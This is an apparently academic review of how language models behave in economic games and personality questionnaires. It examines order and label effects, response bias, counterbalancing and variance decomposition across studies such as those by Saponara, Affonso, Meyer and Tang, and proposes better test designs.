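These figures measure success, so even a precise gap would not show that a model was inconsistent. A chess player who wins more often with white, for example, hasn't changed her preferences. The gaps do matter when comparing models, because a model tested only as first mover may look stronger or weaker than it is.

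### The centipede game

In the centipede game, players A and B take turns choosing whether to take most of a sum of points, which ends the game, or pass, which increases the sum and gives the other player the next turn. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on a version in which the sum starts at 40 points and grows by 40 with each pass. The player who takes gets 75% of the sum, and the other player gets the rest. If B passes on the sixth and last turn, each player gets nothing in the "zero-end" game and 140 points in the "fair-end" game.

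| Turn | Who decides | Points if they take (A, B) | Chance of a pass needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 30, 10 | 14% |
| 2 | B | 20, 60 | 33% |
| 3 | A | 90, 30 | 45% |
| 4 | B | 40, 120 | 54% |
| 5 | A | 150, 50 | passing never pays |
| 6 | B | 60, 180 | passing never pays |

A selfish B takes at the sixth turn because 180 is more than the 0 or 140 B could get by passing. A selfish A who foresees this takes at the fifth turn, since 150 is more than the 60 that B would leave. The same reasoning applies at every earlier turn, so A takes 30 at the start and B gets 10, although both would get more if they passed twice and A then took.

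Real players can't be sure that the other will reason this way. The last column shows how likely the other player must be to pass next for a player to gain by passing now and taking on his next turn. At the second turn, for example, B can take 60. If he passes, he gets 30 if A takes and can take 120 if A passes. If A passes with probability p, B can expect 30 + 90p from passing, which is more than 60 when p is above one third.

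The required probability rises with each turn, and each of B's turns comes after one of A's. Judging by the payoffs, a player who cares about money and is equally hopeful about the other player throughout should therefore take at least as often in B's role as in A's. GPT-5.4 Mini and Llama 3.3 70B were instead less likely on average to take as Player B, and their likelihood of taking dropped at the fourth turn of both games and again at the sixth turn of the fair-end game.

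The drop at the sixth turn makes sense for someone who dislikes inequality. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, taking 180 and leaving A with 60 is worth 180 − 120β to B, where β is B's aversion to being ahead. An equal 140 each is worth 140, so B passes if β is above one third. In the zero-end game, passing would leave both players with nothing, so B takes even with the same β.

The drop at the fourth turn of the zero-end game is harder to explain. Passing there helps B only if A also passes at the fifth turn, which would leave A at least 90 points worse off. A dislike of inequality wouldn't give B a reason to pass either, because A would probably take and leave B far behind.

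GPT-5.4 Mini may have misread the payoffs. It had a less than 23% chance of answering all six comprehension questions correctly, and it almost always missed the one about what B gets if he passes at the second turn and A then takes. B needs this kind of figure to decide whether to pass. Llama 3.3 70B was not among the three models with low comprehension scores, so its drop is harder to attribute to misunderstanding.

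The names of the players and actions don't seem to matter much. Saponara and colleagues report similar results when Player B moved first, and when the letters for "take" and "pass" were swapped. But A and B never decide at the same turn, and at later turns the model is told that both players have passed so far. A difference between even and odd turns could therefore come from the role, the stakes or the history of passing.

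GPT-5.1 always passed in the fair-end game, but it became much more likely to take in the second half of the zero-end game. This fits a player who wants an equal split and expects the other player to want one too. Most of the other models behaved much the same in both games, unlike the human participants. Those models were more stable than GPT-5.1, but stability isn't necessarily a virtue when the payoffs change.

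### Which player the prompt names first

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, compared players called Agent 1 and Agent 2 in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. They trained a classifier to match each player's moves to one of four strategies:

- Always cooperate.
- Always defect.
- Tit-for-tat: copy the other player's last move.
- Win-stay, lose-shift: repeat a move that paid off, and otherwise switch.

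According to the paper's appendix, Agent 1 mostly followed a strategy of always defecting, while Agent 2 cooperated more or adapted to the other player. This is a difference in strategy, and the paper doesn't show that Agent 1 earned more. The paper suggests that models treat the player mentioned first as having higher status or the right to move first, but the comparison can't test this conjecture.

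There are also reasons to doubt the finding itself. The main text breaks down Agent 1's strategies for four models, and always defecting is not the most common strategy for any of them. For GPT-4o, it accounts for only 10.2% of Agent 1's strategies. The disagreement may come from the labelling, because the main text counts strategies assigned by fixed rules as well as those chosen by the classifier. Ten rounds are often too few to identify a strategy. If both players cooperate throughout, for example, their moves fit three of the four strategies equally well.

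Agent 1 may also not have come first in the text that each model read. The template that Huynh and colleagues print for a different game tells each player its own name first, then lists the others. If the prisoner's dilemma prompts did the same, Agent 2 also saw its own name first, and the two players had different numbers but the same position. A better test would vary number and position separately. It would also vary which option meant defection, because here it was always Option A, so a preference for the letter A would have looked like selfishness.

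### Which option comes first

Saponara and colleagues reversed the order of the options in a standard test of social value orientation, which measures how much weight a person gives to someone else's earnings. The test has six questions, each offering nine ways to divide points between oneself and another person. The score is an angle,

angle = arctan((average for the other − 50) / (average for oneself − 50))

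An angle between 22.45° and 57.15° counts as cooperative, and one between −12.04° and 22.45° as individualistic.

Reversing the order of the options should not affect the score, because the options and their consequences stay the same. On average, however, the reversal lowered the models' scores. Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 Nano scored lower, while GPT-5.4 scored higher.

A preference for a position in the list could produce changes in both directions. Suppose a model ignores the points and always picks the first option. With the options in the order Saponara and colleagues print them, it gives itself 78.3 points on average and the other person 66.7, which makes an angle of about 30°. When the lists are reversed, it gives itself 81.7 and the other person 58.3, for an angle of about 15°. Its classification changes from cooperator to individualist, even though its choices never depended on how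 many points anyone received. A model that always picks the last option moves the other way, from about 15° to about 30°.

The real models may not have followed such a crude rule, but even a partial preference for early or late options would move their scores in these directions. All the average scores were within the range of the most common human scores, from 8° to 37°, so a researcher who used only one order would have seen nothing unusual.

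### What an average over two arrangements hides

Researchers often deal with such preferences by counterbalancing, or presenting every arrangement equally often and averaging the results. Suppose a researcher tells the prisoner's dilemma as 100 different stories and asks a model for one choice in each. The model cooperates in 70 stories when A means cooperate and B means defect, but in only 40 when the labels are swapped. The average gives a cooperation rate of 55% but doesn't show the 30-point difference between the two labellings.

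The average across the two arrangements is 55%. If a preference for the letter A raises cooperation in the first arrangement as much as it lowers it in the second, the preference is worth 15 points, and 55% estimates how often the model would cooperate without it. However, the model didn't cooperate 55% of the time in either arrangement, and a company whose product always labels the cooperative option A should expect a rate closer to 70%.

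The average also doesn't show how many answers changed. Both columns below fit the same totals.

| Number of stories | Few changes | Many changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates in both arrangements | 40 | 10 |
| Answers A in both | 30 | 60 |
| Answers B in both | 0 | 30 |
| Defects in both | 30 | 0 |
| **Cooperates when A means cooperate** | 70 | 70 |
| **Cooperates when B means cooperate** | 40 | 40 |
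| **Choices that change with the labels** | 30 | 90 |

In the first column, the model makes the same choice in 70 stories whatever the labels, and cooperates in 40 (57%) of them, so the 55% average describes it fairly well. In the second column, it makes the same choice in only 10 stories, and cooperates in all of them. In the other 90, its choice depends on which letter labels each option, so the 55% average is almost no evidence of its attitude to cooperation.

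To tell the two cases apart, the researcher has to compare the two answers to each story, not just the totals. Some answers will also change by chance, so she should repeat each story without swapping the labels and count how many answers change. If A is always listed first, she also has to vary the letter and the position separately, which makes four arrangements. The average angles that Saponara and colleagues report have the same limitation as the totals, because they don't show how many individual choices changed when the order was reversed.

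### Responding to earlier rounds

In a repeated game with the same partner, a good player usually responds to what the partner has done. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard on this between November 2023 and January 2024. In its version of the trust game, the sender could send 0, 4, 8 or 12 points. Some games lasted one round, and others up to six.

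ChatGPT-4 and Claude exchanged more points at the start of a six-round game than in a one-round game, which is sensible because early trust can lead to gains later. Bard did not follow this pattern. The models' reactions to their partners' moves seemed random rather than stable, although ChatGPT-4 improved somewhat when given a selfish or unselfish persona. All three models are now several generations old.

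*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models on a "collective-risk dilemma". Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the pool reaches the target of 120 units, the players keep whatever they have left. Otherwise, they all lose everything with a known probability. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round. The prompt for each round contains the rules and a record of all earlier contributions.

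In some of the games, a single model played with five partners who followed a fixed script. If the partners always pay 4, they fill the pool in six rounds without help. If they always pay nothing, the model can't reach the target alone. In both cases, the outcome is settled well before the last round, and any later payment only costs the model money. The first two columns of figures show how much the models still paid, averaged over 50 games with each type of partner. The last two come from a wider set of games and show how often a model paid nothing in the final round.

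| Model | Units paid after the outcome was settled, partners pay 0 | Same, partners pay 4 | Skipped a final payment that was needed | Skipped one that the others could cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 9% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0% | 9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2% | 53% |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 8.1 | 93% | 93% |
| Grok 4.20 | 11.1 | 16.2 | 0% | 4% |

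The first three models almost always stopped paying once further payments were pointless. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 kept paying even though this helped nobody, so neither selfishness nor generosity can explain it. These two models may have miscounted, since the prompt listed the individual payments but not the total in the pool.

GPT-5.6 Luna's final payments depended on the state of the pool. It rarely skipped a payment that was needed, but skipped about half of those the other players could cover. Qwen3-235B skipped the final payment equally often in both situations, so it seems to have been reacting to the round number.

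This habit lowered the expected payoff. If everyone has paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds, each player has 22 left. Paying once more leaves 20 for certain if the others pay too, while skipping leaves 22 but risks losing them all. Skipping is worth 19.8 units on average if the risk is 10%, already less than 20, and only 2.2 if the risk is 90%. A player who expects the others to drop out has a reason to skip, but Qwen3-235B skipped even when its five scripted partners had paid their share in every round. Its dropout rate also varied widely with the wording of the prompt.

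Models can respond to generous partners by paying more or by paying less. Claude Haiku 4.5 paid about 15 units in total alongside partners who always paid 4, and 8 alongside partners who paid nothing. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3-235B paid more alongside the partners who paid nothing. Generous partners make a player's own payments less necessary, so paying less alongside them can be a sensible response to the pool rather than a failure to reciprocate.

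### The model's own first move

A model called through an API keeps no memory between requests, so earlier rounds can affect it only if the prompt describes them. That description includes the model's own moves, so a high opening payment made by chance may lead the model to keep paying high amounts. Two runs of the same game can therefore end very differently.

Huynh and colleagues found that the rule "repeat your previous move" correctly predicts 78% to 98% of decisions, depending on the model. For four of the five models, the rule "always pay 2" does nearly as well or slightly better, so this result is not strong evidence that those models follow their own record. A model that always pays 2 because it treats 2 as a fair share would also repeat its previous move every time.

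Grok 4.20 is the exception, because "always pay 2" predicts only 41% of its decisions, while "repeat your previous move" predicts 86%. With scripted partners, its opening move largely determined its total payment, and that move varied between runs of the same game. Its total in one game is therefore a poor estimate of how much it generally contributes. A researcher could test directly whether the record causes the repetition by changing the first payment in the record and checking whether the later payments change with it.

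A first move may also affect how the other players act. In games that mixed Grok 4.20 with one other model, for each additional unit in Grok's average opening payment, each GPT-5.6 Luna player paid 3.7 fewer units over the remaining rounds, while each Qwen3-235B player paid 0.8 units more. Huynh and colleagues did not assign the openings at random, so they caution that these associations don't prove that the opening caused the difference.

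### Earlier tasks in the same conversation

Before the centipede game, Saponara and colleagues told each model that it had already completed a different task, the social value orientation test, and listed a human participant's answers as the model's own. According to the published regression, which pools all eight models, raising the recorded score from 8° to 37° lowered the probability of taking at the third turn from about 74% to 50% in the zero-end game, and from about 70% to 35% in the fair-end game.

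This is closer to a persona than to natural carry-over, because the prompt gave the score a descriptive label and told the model that it "must act accordingly during other tasks". The models could follow a description of someone's preferences, but without the invented record, their own scores on the test had no detectable relationship with their play in the centipede game.

In the trust games run by Ou and colleagues, earlier tasks may have had an unintended effect on later results. The researchers used the companies' chat websites, where the conversation stayed in the model's memory, and each request had the model play 30 one-round games against itself. The 600 to 700 games for each model and persona therefore came from 20 to 24 requests, and most of the "one-shot" games followed others in the same conversation. The models also played without a persona before they played as selfish or unselfish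 characters, so the order could explain some of the difference between these conditions. Starting a new conversation for every game would remove this problem. Running the tasks in both orders, each time in a new conversation, would measure how much one task affects the next.

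## How can a stable disposition be told apart from a reaction to context?

A model that gives away half of its money may be generous, or it may be reacting to the story, to its role or to the letters that label the options. Repeating one prompt can't separate these explanations. The usual solution is a crossed design, in which researchers test every model several times on every combination of role, order and frame. If model A instead gets only a story about friends and model B only a story about business, a difference between their answers could come from the models or from the stories.

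### Splitting a choice into parts

A crossed design lets a researcher write each choice as a sum:

choice = overall average + context + model + model-by-context + noise

The context term is how much a context raises or lowers the choices of all the models. The model term is how far one model is above or below the others across all contexts. The model-by-context term, or interaction, is how far one model's reaction to a context differs from the reaction the models share. Noise is the variation between runs of the same prompt.

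Suppose two models play a dictator game in two frames and give away these percentages on average:

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Model B | 30% | 10% | 20% |

The overall average is 30%. Model A averages 10 points above it and model B 10 points below. Frame 1 adds 10 points and frame 2 subtracts 10. Adding these effects to the average gives the exact value in every cell (for model A in frame 1, 30 + 10 + 10 = 50), so the interaction is zero. The variance, the average squared distance from 30, is 200, and the models and the frames account for 100 each. The frame changes how much both models give, but A gives more than B in both frames.

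Now suppose the percentages are these:

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Model B | 10% | 50% | 30% |

In the second table, both models average 30%, and so do both frames. The whole variance of 400 therefore comes from the interaction between model and frame, and neither model shows a general disposition to give more than the other. The first table gives a reason to expect that A would also give more than B in a third frame, but the second does not. Model A may still behave consistently within each frame. For example, it may always give half to a friend and a tenth to a business partner, which would help predict what it gives in another story about a friend.

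Repeated runs separate the interaction from noise. With one run per cell, the pattern in the second table could be due to chance. If a model's answers have a standard deviation of 20 points from run to run, the average of 100 runs has a standard error of 2 points, so chance can't explain a swing of 40 points.

The share of variance due to the model also depends on which contexts the researcher picked. If the two frames in the first table were more alike, so that A gave 45% and 35% and B gave 25% and 15%, the models would be as far apart as before. But the variance due to the frames would fall to 25, and the models' share would rise from 50% to 80%. A statement such as "80% of the variation comes from the model" is therefore meaningful only with a description of the contexts.

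Comparing behaviour across roles takes a little more care, because a proposer and a responder make different decisions, so a large difference between the roles is expected. The evidence for a stable disposition is stronger if the models that stand out in one role also stand out in the other, and if a theory such as Fehr and Schmidt's predicts the exceptions.

Even a large model term doesn't prove that a model has a disposition, because a response bias can also produce a large term. If every prompt asks how much to give, a model that tends to answer with high numbers will look generous in every frame. To tell the two apart, the researcher has to ask in half of the prompts how much the model would keep. A generous model will give lower numbers in those prompts, while a model with the response bias will still give high ones.

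### Reversing the question

Psychologists use the same idea in questionnaires. A test of neuroticism may contain forward items, such as "I worry about things", and reversed items, such as "I keep my cool". The reversed items distinguish anxious people, who agree only with the forward items, from people who agree with everything.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff applied this test to models in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They write an answer x as

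x = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the trait, and b is the response bias. The number k is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reversed one. Averaged over many items, the noise cancels, and the two means are

forward mean = θ + b

reversed mean = 2m − θ + b

The bias raises both means, while the trait raises one and lowers the other. Solving for the two unknowns gives

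θ = m + (forward mean − reversed mean) / 2

b = (forward mean + reversed mean) / 2 − m

On a scale from 1 to 5, the midpoint is 3. Three respondents might then look like this:

| Forward mean | Reversed mean | Trait (θ) | Bias (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The first respondent's answers reflect only bias, since the trait is at the midpoint. The second respondent's reflect only the trait, and the third's reflect both. A questionnaire with only forward items would give the first two the same score of 4. A questionnaire with only reversed items, scored in the usual way by subtracting each answer from 6, would give the first respondent a 2, so the same person would look anxious on one questionnaire and calm on the other.

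The formulas also work for games. In the earlier example of 100 prisoner's dilemma stories, the model cooperated in 70 when A meant cooperate and in 40 when B did. It therefore chose A in 70 stories under the first labelling and in 60 under the second. With a midpoint of 50, θ is 50 + (70 − 60)/2 = 55 and b is (70 + 60)/2 − 50 = 15. These match the 55% cooperation and 15-point preference for A found earlier.

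### How much of a profile is bias?

To compare a whole group of respondents, Meyer and colleagues use the correlation ρ between forward and reversed means. If trait and bias are independent and there are enough items to ignore the noise, both means have a variance equal to the trait variance plus the bias variance. Their covariance is the bias variance minus the trait variance. The share of the differences between respondents that comes from bias is therefore

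bias share = (1 + ρ) / 2

A correlation of −1 means that respondents differ only in the trait, and a correlation of +1 means that they differ only in bias.

One study gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models (46 open-weight and 10 proprietary) and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. In people, the correlation ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 across the five traits, so bias accounted for 9–16% of the differences. In models, it ranged from +0.61 to +0.81, and bias accounted for 81–90%. Five of the models gave the same number for every item. Excluding them lowers the correlations to between +0.55 and +0.74 and the bias share to about 78–87%.

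These percentages apply only to the personality traits, but a related problem appeared across all 29 instruments in the study. The other 24 measured attitudes to risk, some by questionnaire and some by choices such as picking between lotteries. Researchers usually take it as a good sign if the answers to different items on a test agree. For models, this agreement depended almost entirely on the proportion of reversed items, with a correlation of −0.95, compared with −0.41 for people. Models' agreement was high when nearly all the items pointed the same way and about zero when half were reversed. Consistent answers on a test whose items nearly all point the same way are therefore poor evidence that a model has the trait.

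The choice tasks were no less prone to response bias than the questionnaires. If the risky option in a lottery task is always labelled B, a model that tends to choose B will appear consistently risk-seeking. Problems in which the risky option has the other label serve the same purpose as reversed items in a questionnaire.

Reversing the answer scale for every item didn't help, because a bias then pushes all the answers in the opposite direction, and they agree with each other as much as before. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the scale for only half the items, which nobody has yet tested in this way. In a game, the equivalent is swapping the labels in half the prompts.

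Better models had less bias but still had some. Fourteen of the instruments had enough items in both directions to measure it. The average size of the bias was 0.48 for the open-weight models and 0.23 for the proprietary ones. It was 0.09 for the average person, but this is a demanding standard because biases in opposite directions cancel when people are averaged. The proprietary models compared better with individual people. On the personality questionnaire, their typical bias matched the human median for agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice the median for openness and extraversion. Among the open-weight models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, model size made little difference to the bias.

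The bias share only describes how models differ from each other, so a high value doesn't by itself show that they have no traits. If every model had a true agreeableness of 4.5 and they differed only in a slight tendency to choose high numbers, the bias share would be 100% even though every model was very agreeable. Most of the models' trait estimates were close to the midpoint, so that isn't what happened here. But the distinction matters for evaluators because developers may train most models towards the same kind of helpfulness.

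The questionnaire items may also be unsuitable for models. For example, models don't go to parties, so their answers to items about parties may not reflect anything they do. The main experiment used a single prompt wording at temperature 0, with each item in a new conversation. It covered questionnaire items and risky choices, but not the social dilemmas and bargaining games in which researchers usually look for fairness. The result is a strong reason to check for response bias in those games, but the figure of 81–90% may not apply to them.

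### Differences that a constant bias can't explain

Models differ in more than a general preference for high or low answers. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open-weight models rate over 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting, concrete, funny or masculine a word is. Each model rated each word five times on each scale at temperature 1, giving about 75 million ratings in total.

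This is a crossed design with words as the contexts, and they analysed it with the same sum as above. The word term is the part of a word's rating that the models share. The model term is a model's tendency to rate everything high or low, which they treat as bias. The interaction is the part specific to one model's rating of one word. On average, the word term accounted for 32.1% of the variance and the interaction for 16.9%, with the rest split between bias and noise. The interaction ranged from 4.8% for ratings of how positive a word is to 34.0% for ratings of how masculine or feminine it is. In data simulated without an interaction, the same analysis never attributed more than about 0.03% of the variance to one, so chance can't explain the result.

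The interaction was a sign of instability in the second table above, but here it is evidence of individuality, because the researcher wants to know something different. A model that gives more money in every frame may be generous, so the model term is of interest. But researchers learn little about the words from a model that rates all of them highly. An interaction is more informative when it follows a pattern across many contexts than when it is a reversal between two.

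Kriegmair and Wulff tested for such a pattern by predicting each model's unusual ratings on one scale from its unusual ratings on the other 13. These predictions explained 1.7 to 3.4 times as much variance as predictions from another model's unusual ratings, so the links between a model's unusual ratings on different scales are partly specific to that model.

However, their analysis removes only a bias that moves all of a model's ratings by the same amount. Suppose one model rates two words 7 and 1, and another rates them 5 and 3. Both models average 4 and agree about which word deserves the higher rating, but the first uses the ends of the scale and the second stays near the middle. The total variance is 5, with 4 from differences between the words and 1 from the interaction between model and word. The analysis would count that 1, or 20% of the variance, as individual opinion, although the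 models differ only in how they use the scale.

This can't be the whole explanation. If models differed only in how far they stretched the scale, their unusual ratings would all follow the shared opinion of the words, and one model's would predict another's as well as its own. But stretching may account for part of the 16.9%. Almost all the scales also ran in only one direction, so a stronger preference for high numbers on some kinds of words would count as opinion too. Each word would have to be rated in both directions to settle this, because reversing the scale for half of the words would give different words different directions. Kriegmair and Wulff did this only for how positive a word is, by having the models rate how positive and how negative each word was and subtracting the second rating from the first.

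The sample of words is very large, but it covers only one kind of situation, rating a single word without surrounding text. Kriegmair and Wulff argue that such ratings show how a model would evaluate almost any situation. They also say it is an open question whether the differences appear in ordinary contexts or predict other behaviour, and this second view is more cautious and better supported.

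### The persona or the model underneath?

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) tested a disposition under a strong change of context. It gave five models (Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek v3) five personas each (neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate). The 25 combinations answered open-ended prompts and used a list of criteria to judge which of two other answers was kinder. The method combined these verdicts into one score for each combination, giving more weight to judges that scored well themselves.

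The paper reports that the persona explained 79% of the variance in these scores and the model 21%, and concludes that models have dispositions that persist across prompts. The 21% is the variance of the five models' average scores, which corresponds to the model term. But the 79% is all the remaining variance, including the interaction between model and persona and any noise in the scores.

For the first invented table, the same calculation correctly attributes 50% to the model and 50% to the frame. For the second, it attributes 0% to the model and 100% to the frame, although both frames have the same average. Starting with the frames instead of the models reverses those percentages. The personas by themselves therefore contributed at most 79%, and possibly much less.

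The share of variance explained by persona also affects how to interpret the 21% explained by model. If the 25 scores were random numbers unrelated to model or persona, grouping them by model would still explain about 17% of their variance on average (4 divided by 24), so 21% would be weak evidence of a lasting difference between models. But if the personas explained 60%, chance would give the models only about 8% (a fifth of the remaining 40%), and 21% would be much better evidence. Splitting the variance into model, persona and interaction would show which case applies, and the 25 published scores are enough to calculate this.

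Chang and colleagues controlled well for presentation order. Each judge compared every pair of answers in both orders, and they recorded a tie if its preference changed with the order. This precaution was necessary. In a separate test with smaller models, Claude 3 Haiku chose the second answer in both orders for 26% of pairs, and GPT 4.1 Nano chose the first for 24%, even though the judges had first reflected on each answer separately.

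Five models were scored for kindness on prompts from three sources: questions from a Reddit forum, moral dilemmas about AI, and the opening messages of real conversations with chatbots. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on all three. GPT 4.1 came third on the Reddit questions and last on the other two, while Grok 4 rose from fourth to second. Kendall's W for the three rankings is 0.8, compared with an average of about 0.33 for three unrelated rankings. This is good evidence of a fairly stable order, at least among models without a special persona.

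The personas are a narrower sample. The researchers chose five that were positive and different from one another, and a cruel persona would probably have increased the persona's share. The split therefore applies only to these five characters and doesn't measure the effect of a typical system prompt.

### When models meet different partners

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports the largest differences between models. Affonso tested 25 models on 38 games, including prisoner's dilemmas, auctions, trust games and bargaining. In the ten games about cooperation, the average cooperation rate ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

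Response bias is an unlikely explanation. Affonso replaced the option names with neutral letters, randomly chose one of six letter pairs for each game, and varied the order of the options between rounds. A model that always picked the first option or the letter J would end up near 50%, not at 1.5%.

A bigger problem is that the two models at the ends of the range, GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.6, didn't face the same partners. The study combines two designs. In the first, 16 mostly cheaper models, including GPT-5 Nano, played each other, themselves and a set of scripted strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the partner's last move. In the second, nine frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only the scripted strategies.

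This matters because some models react strongly to their partners. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected. If its partners cooperated in a share q of the previous rounds, its cooperation rate after the first round would be

0.928q + 0.045(1 − q)

The cooperation rate is about 72% if q is 0.76, but only 22% if q is 0.2. The 71.5% figure describes Claude Opus 4.6 with a particular set of partners. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 2.1% of the time after cooperation and 1.0% after defection, so its rate would be very low with any partner.

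The conditional rates are therefore better evidence of a difference between the models than the overall rates. After a partner cooperated, one model nearly always cooperated and the other almost never did. The gap is also large within the first design, where Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 56.8% of the time with the same kinds of partners that GPT-5 Nano had.

Other conclusions of the study are harder to separate from the choice of partners. Two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 40% of the time, while the four larger Claude models cooperated 69–72% of the time. Affonso interprets this as a sign that more capable Claude models cooperate more. But both Haiku versions were in the first design and all four larger models were in the second. If the Haiku models also reciprocate, partners such as GPT-5 Nano would have lowered their rates. Running the larger models against the same 16 partners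 would show how much of the 30-point gap remains.

An average over ten rounds can also hide differences in how models' behaviour changes from round to round. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in nearly every first round and 57% of the time in the tenth. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56% of the time overall. It started at 87% and was still above 54% in the ninth round, but it never cooperated in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate.

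The 38 games cover a wide range of payoffs, but nearly all the evidence comes from one abstract description of each game. Affonso planned to add cover stories and personas but did not run them at scale. Cobben and colleagues' results suggest that this is a serious gap. In their one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus stopped cooperating when the story was removed. In Affonso's games, which also had no story, the same model cooperated in almost every first round. The obvious difference is that his games continued after the first round, so early cooperation could lead to higher payoffs later. A model's cooperation rate thus depends on the story, the partner and the number of rounds, even if the ranking of some models stays the same.

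The wide range of games shows how far a tendency in one kind of game extends to others. Models that cooperated more also tended to trust more, but they did not demand less in bargaining games, so a high cooperation rate is weak evidence that a model would negotiate generously.

The paper also reports inconsistent trial counts, with 54,560 for the first design and about 3,300 for the second, but 51,906 in total. Some planned trials may have failed, but the mismatch makes it hard to know how many games each comparison is based on.

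### A stable pattern in one format

The format of a prompt can affect results more than chance variation between runs does. In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) gave 11 open-weight models questions from two benchmarks of social bias and fair treatment. They displayed the answer options in 11 ways, for example with letters, with numbers or not at all, and asked for the answer either before or after the reasons. They ran each of the 22 resulting formats five times.

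For a given model and topic, the format accounted for a median of 54% to 91% of the variation in the score, depending on which of four scores was used. If the format made no difference, this figure would still be about 19% on average, because 22 small groups always differ a little by chance. The format therefore clearly had an effect, and the models' rankings also changed a great deal between formats.

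However, a large share of variance can reflect a small change in behaviour. Each score averages the answers to at least 200 questions, so there is little noise, and even a small effect of format can account for much of the variation between scores. Tang and colleagues report that one model's most extreme score on a topic was 57 times its fairest. The two scores were 0.122 and −0.002, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the ratio is so large mainly because the second is close to zero.

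The researchers instead had two copies of the same model discuss a benchmark question over several rounds. One copy had an identity, such as a Black physician or an older farmer, and the other had none. When the two disagreed, the researchers recorded whether each copy switched to the other's previous answer. They collected 8 million transcripts from eight models on three benchmarks.

Telling a copy in its prompt that it was a person of a particular race, age or gender changed how often it switched. For 10 of the 48 combinations of model and demographic label, the effect was statistically significant on all three benchmarks, and in all ten the copy switched less. Most of these cases involved Ministral and Qwen models. Significant results on all three benchmarks are very unlikely to be chance, even with 48 combinations tested. The comparison subtracts one switching rate from another for the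 same model, so a general tendency to switch or to stay cancels out.

Tang and colleagues call such patterns stable behavioural signatures. But they used the same format in every conversation, with no answer options displayed and the reasons always before the answer. Their first experiment showed that format has a large effect on scores, so an obvious test is whether the signatures persist when the format changes. Switching rates may be less sensitive to format than benchmark scores are, but agreement across three benchmarks can't establish this when all three used the same format.

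There is also a simpler explanation for the reduced switching. The prompts didn't tell a copy which of the previous answers was its own, so "not switching" means giving the same answer again. Suppose two copies answer yes or no and completely ignore the discussion. If both say yes half the time, then after a disagreement the first copy will match the other's previous answer half the time. Now give the first copy an identity that makes it say yes 90% of the time. Disagreements in which it said yes and the other said no have a probability of 45%, and the opposite kind 5%. It matches the other's previous answer with a probability of 10% after the first kind and 90% after the second, so its switching rate is

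(0.45 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) / 0.5 = 18%

The switching rate drops from 50% to 18%, and the copy seems stubborn although it never considered the other's argument. An identity can therefore reduce switching just by making a copy's answers more one-sided, or increase it by making them less so. The pattern could still be a lasting property of the models, but it may reflect how strongly a label affects their answers rather than how firmly they hold a position. To separate these explanations, the researchers could run the same rounds without showing the copies the discussion.

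### Building a better test

A misunderstanding of the task can look like a disposition, so the first check is whether the model understood it. In Affonso's games, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 14% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 22% after its partner had defected. He suggests contrarian reasoning or a side effect of training as the cause, but the model may also have misread the record of earlier rounds. According to the paper's supplement, the letter for cooperation could change from one round to the next. If it did, a model that assumed each letter kept its meaning would be wrong about what its partner had done.

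A researcher can ask the model what each player would earn under each outcome and what the partner did in the previous round. Asking in a separate conversation is safer because an extra question can change the model's choice, as the question about emotions did in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Researchers should report results for models that answer incorrectly separately rather than drop them, because the same misunderstanding may occur when people use the model.

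The next step is to counterbalance the letters and positions of the options, and the direction of the question if the answer is a number. Choosing an arrangement at random for each prompt, as Affonso did, is enough to keep the arrangement from biasing the average. But finding out which choices depend on the labels requires showing the model the same description in more than one arrangement.

Many descriptions are usually worth more than many runs. Suppose a model's average gift varies between descriptions with a standard deviation of 20 points, and its answers to any one description also vary by 20 points from run to run. A researcher who can afford 400 runs might use them in these ways:

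| Descriptions | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 20.0 points |
| 10 | 40 | 6.4 points |
| 40 | 10 | 3.3 points |
| 400 | 1 | 1.4 points |

The standard error here is the square root of 400/C + 400/(C × n), where C is the number of descriptions and n is the number of runs of each. With one description, extra runs reduce only the second term, so the error never falls below 20 points. The last row gives the most precise average, but with one run per description the researcher can't separate the interaction from noise. Forty descriptions with ten runs each is a reasonable compromise.

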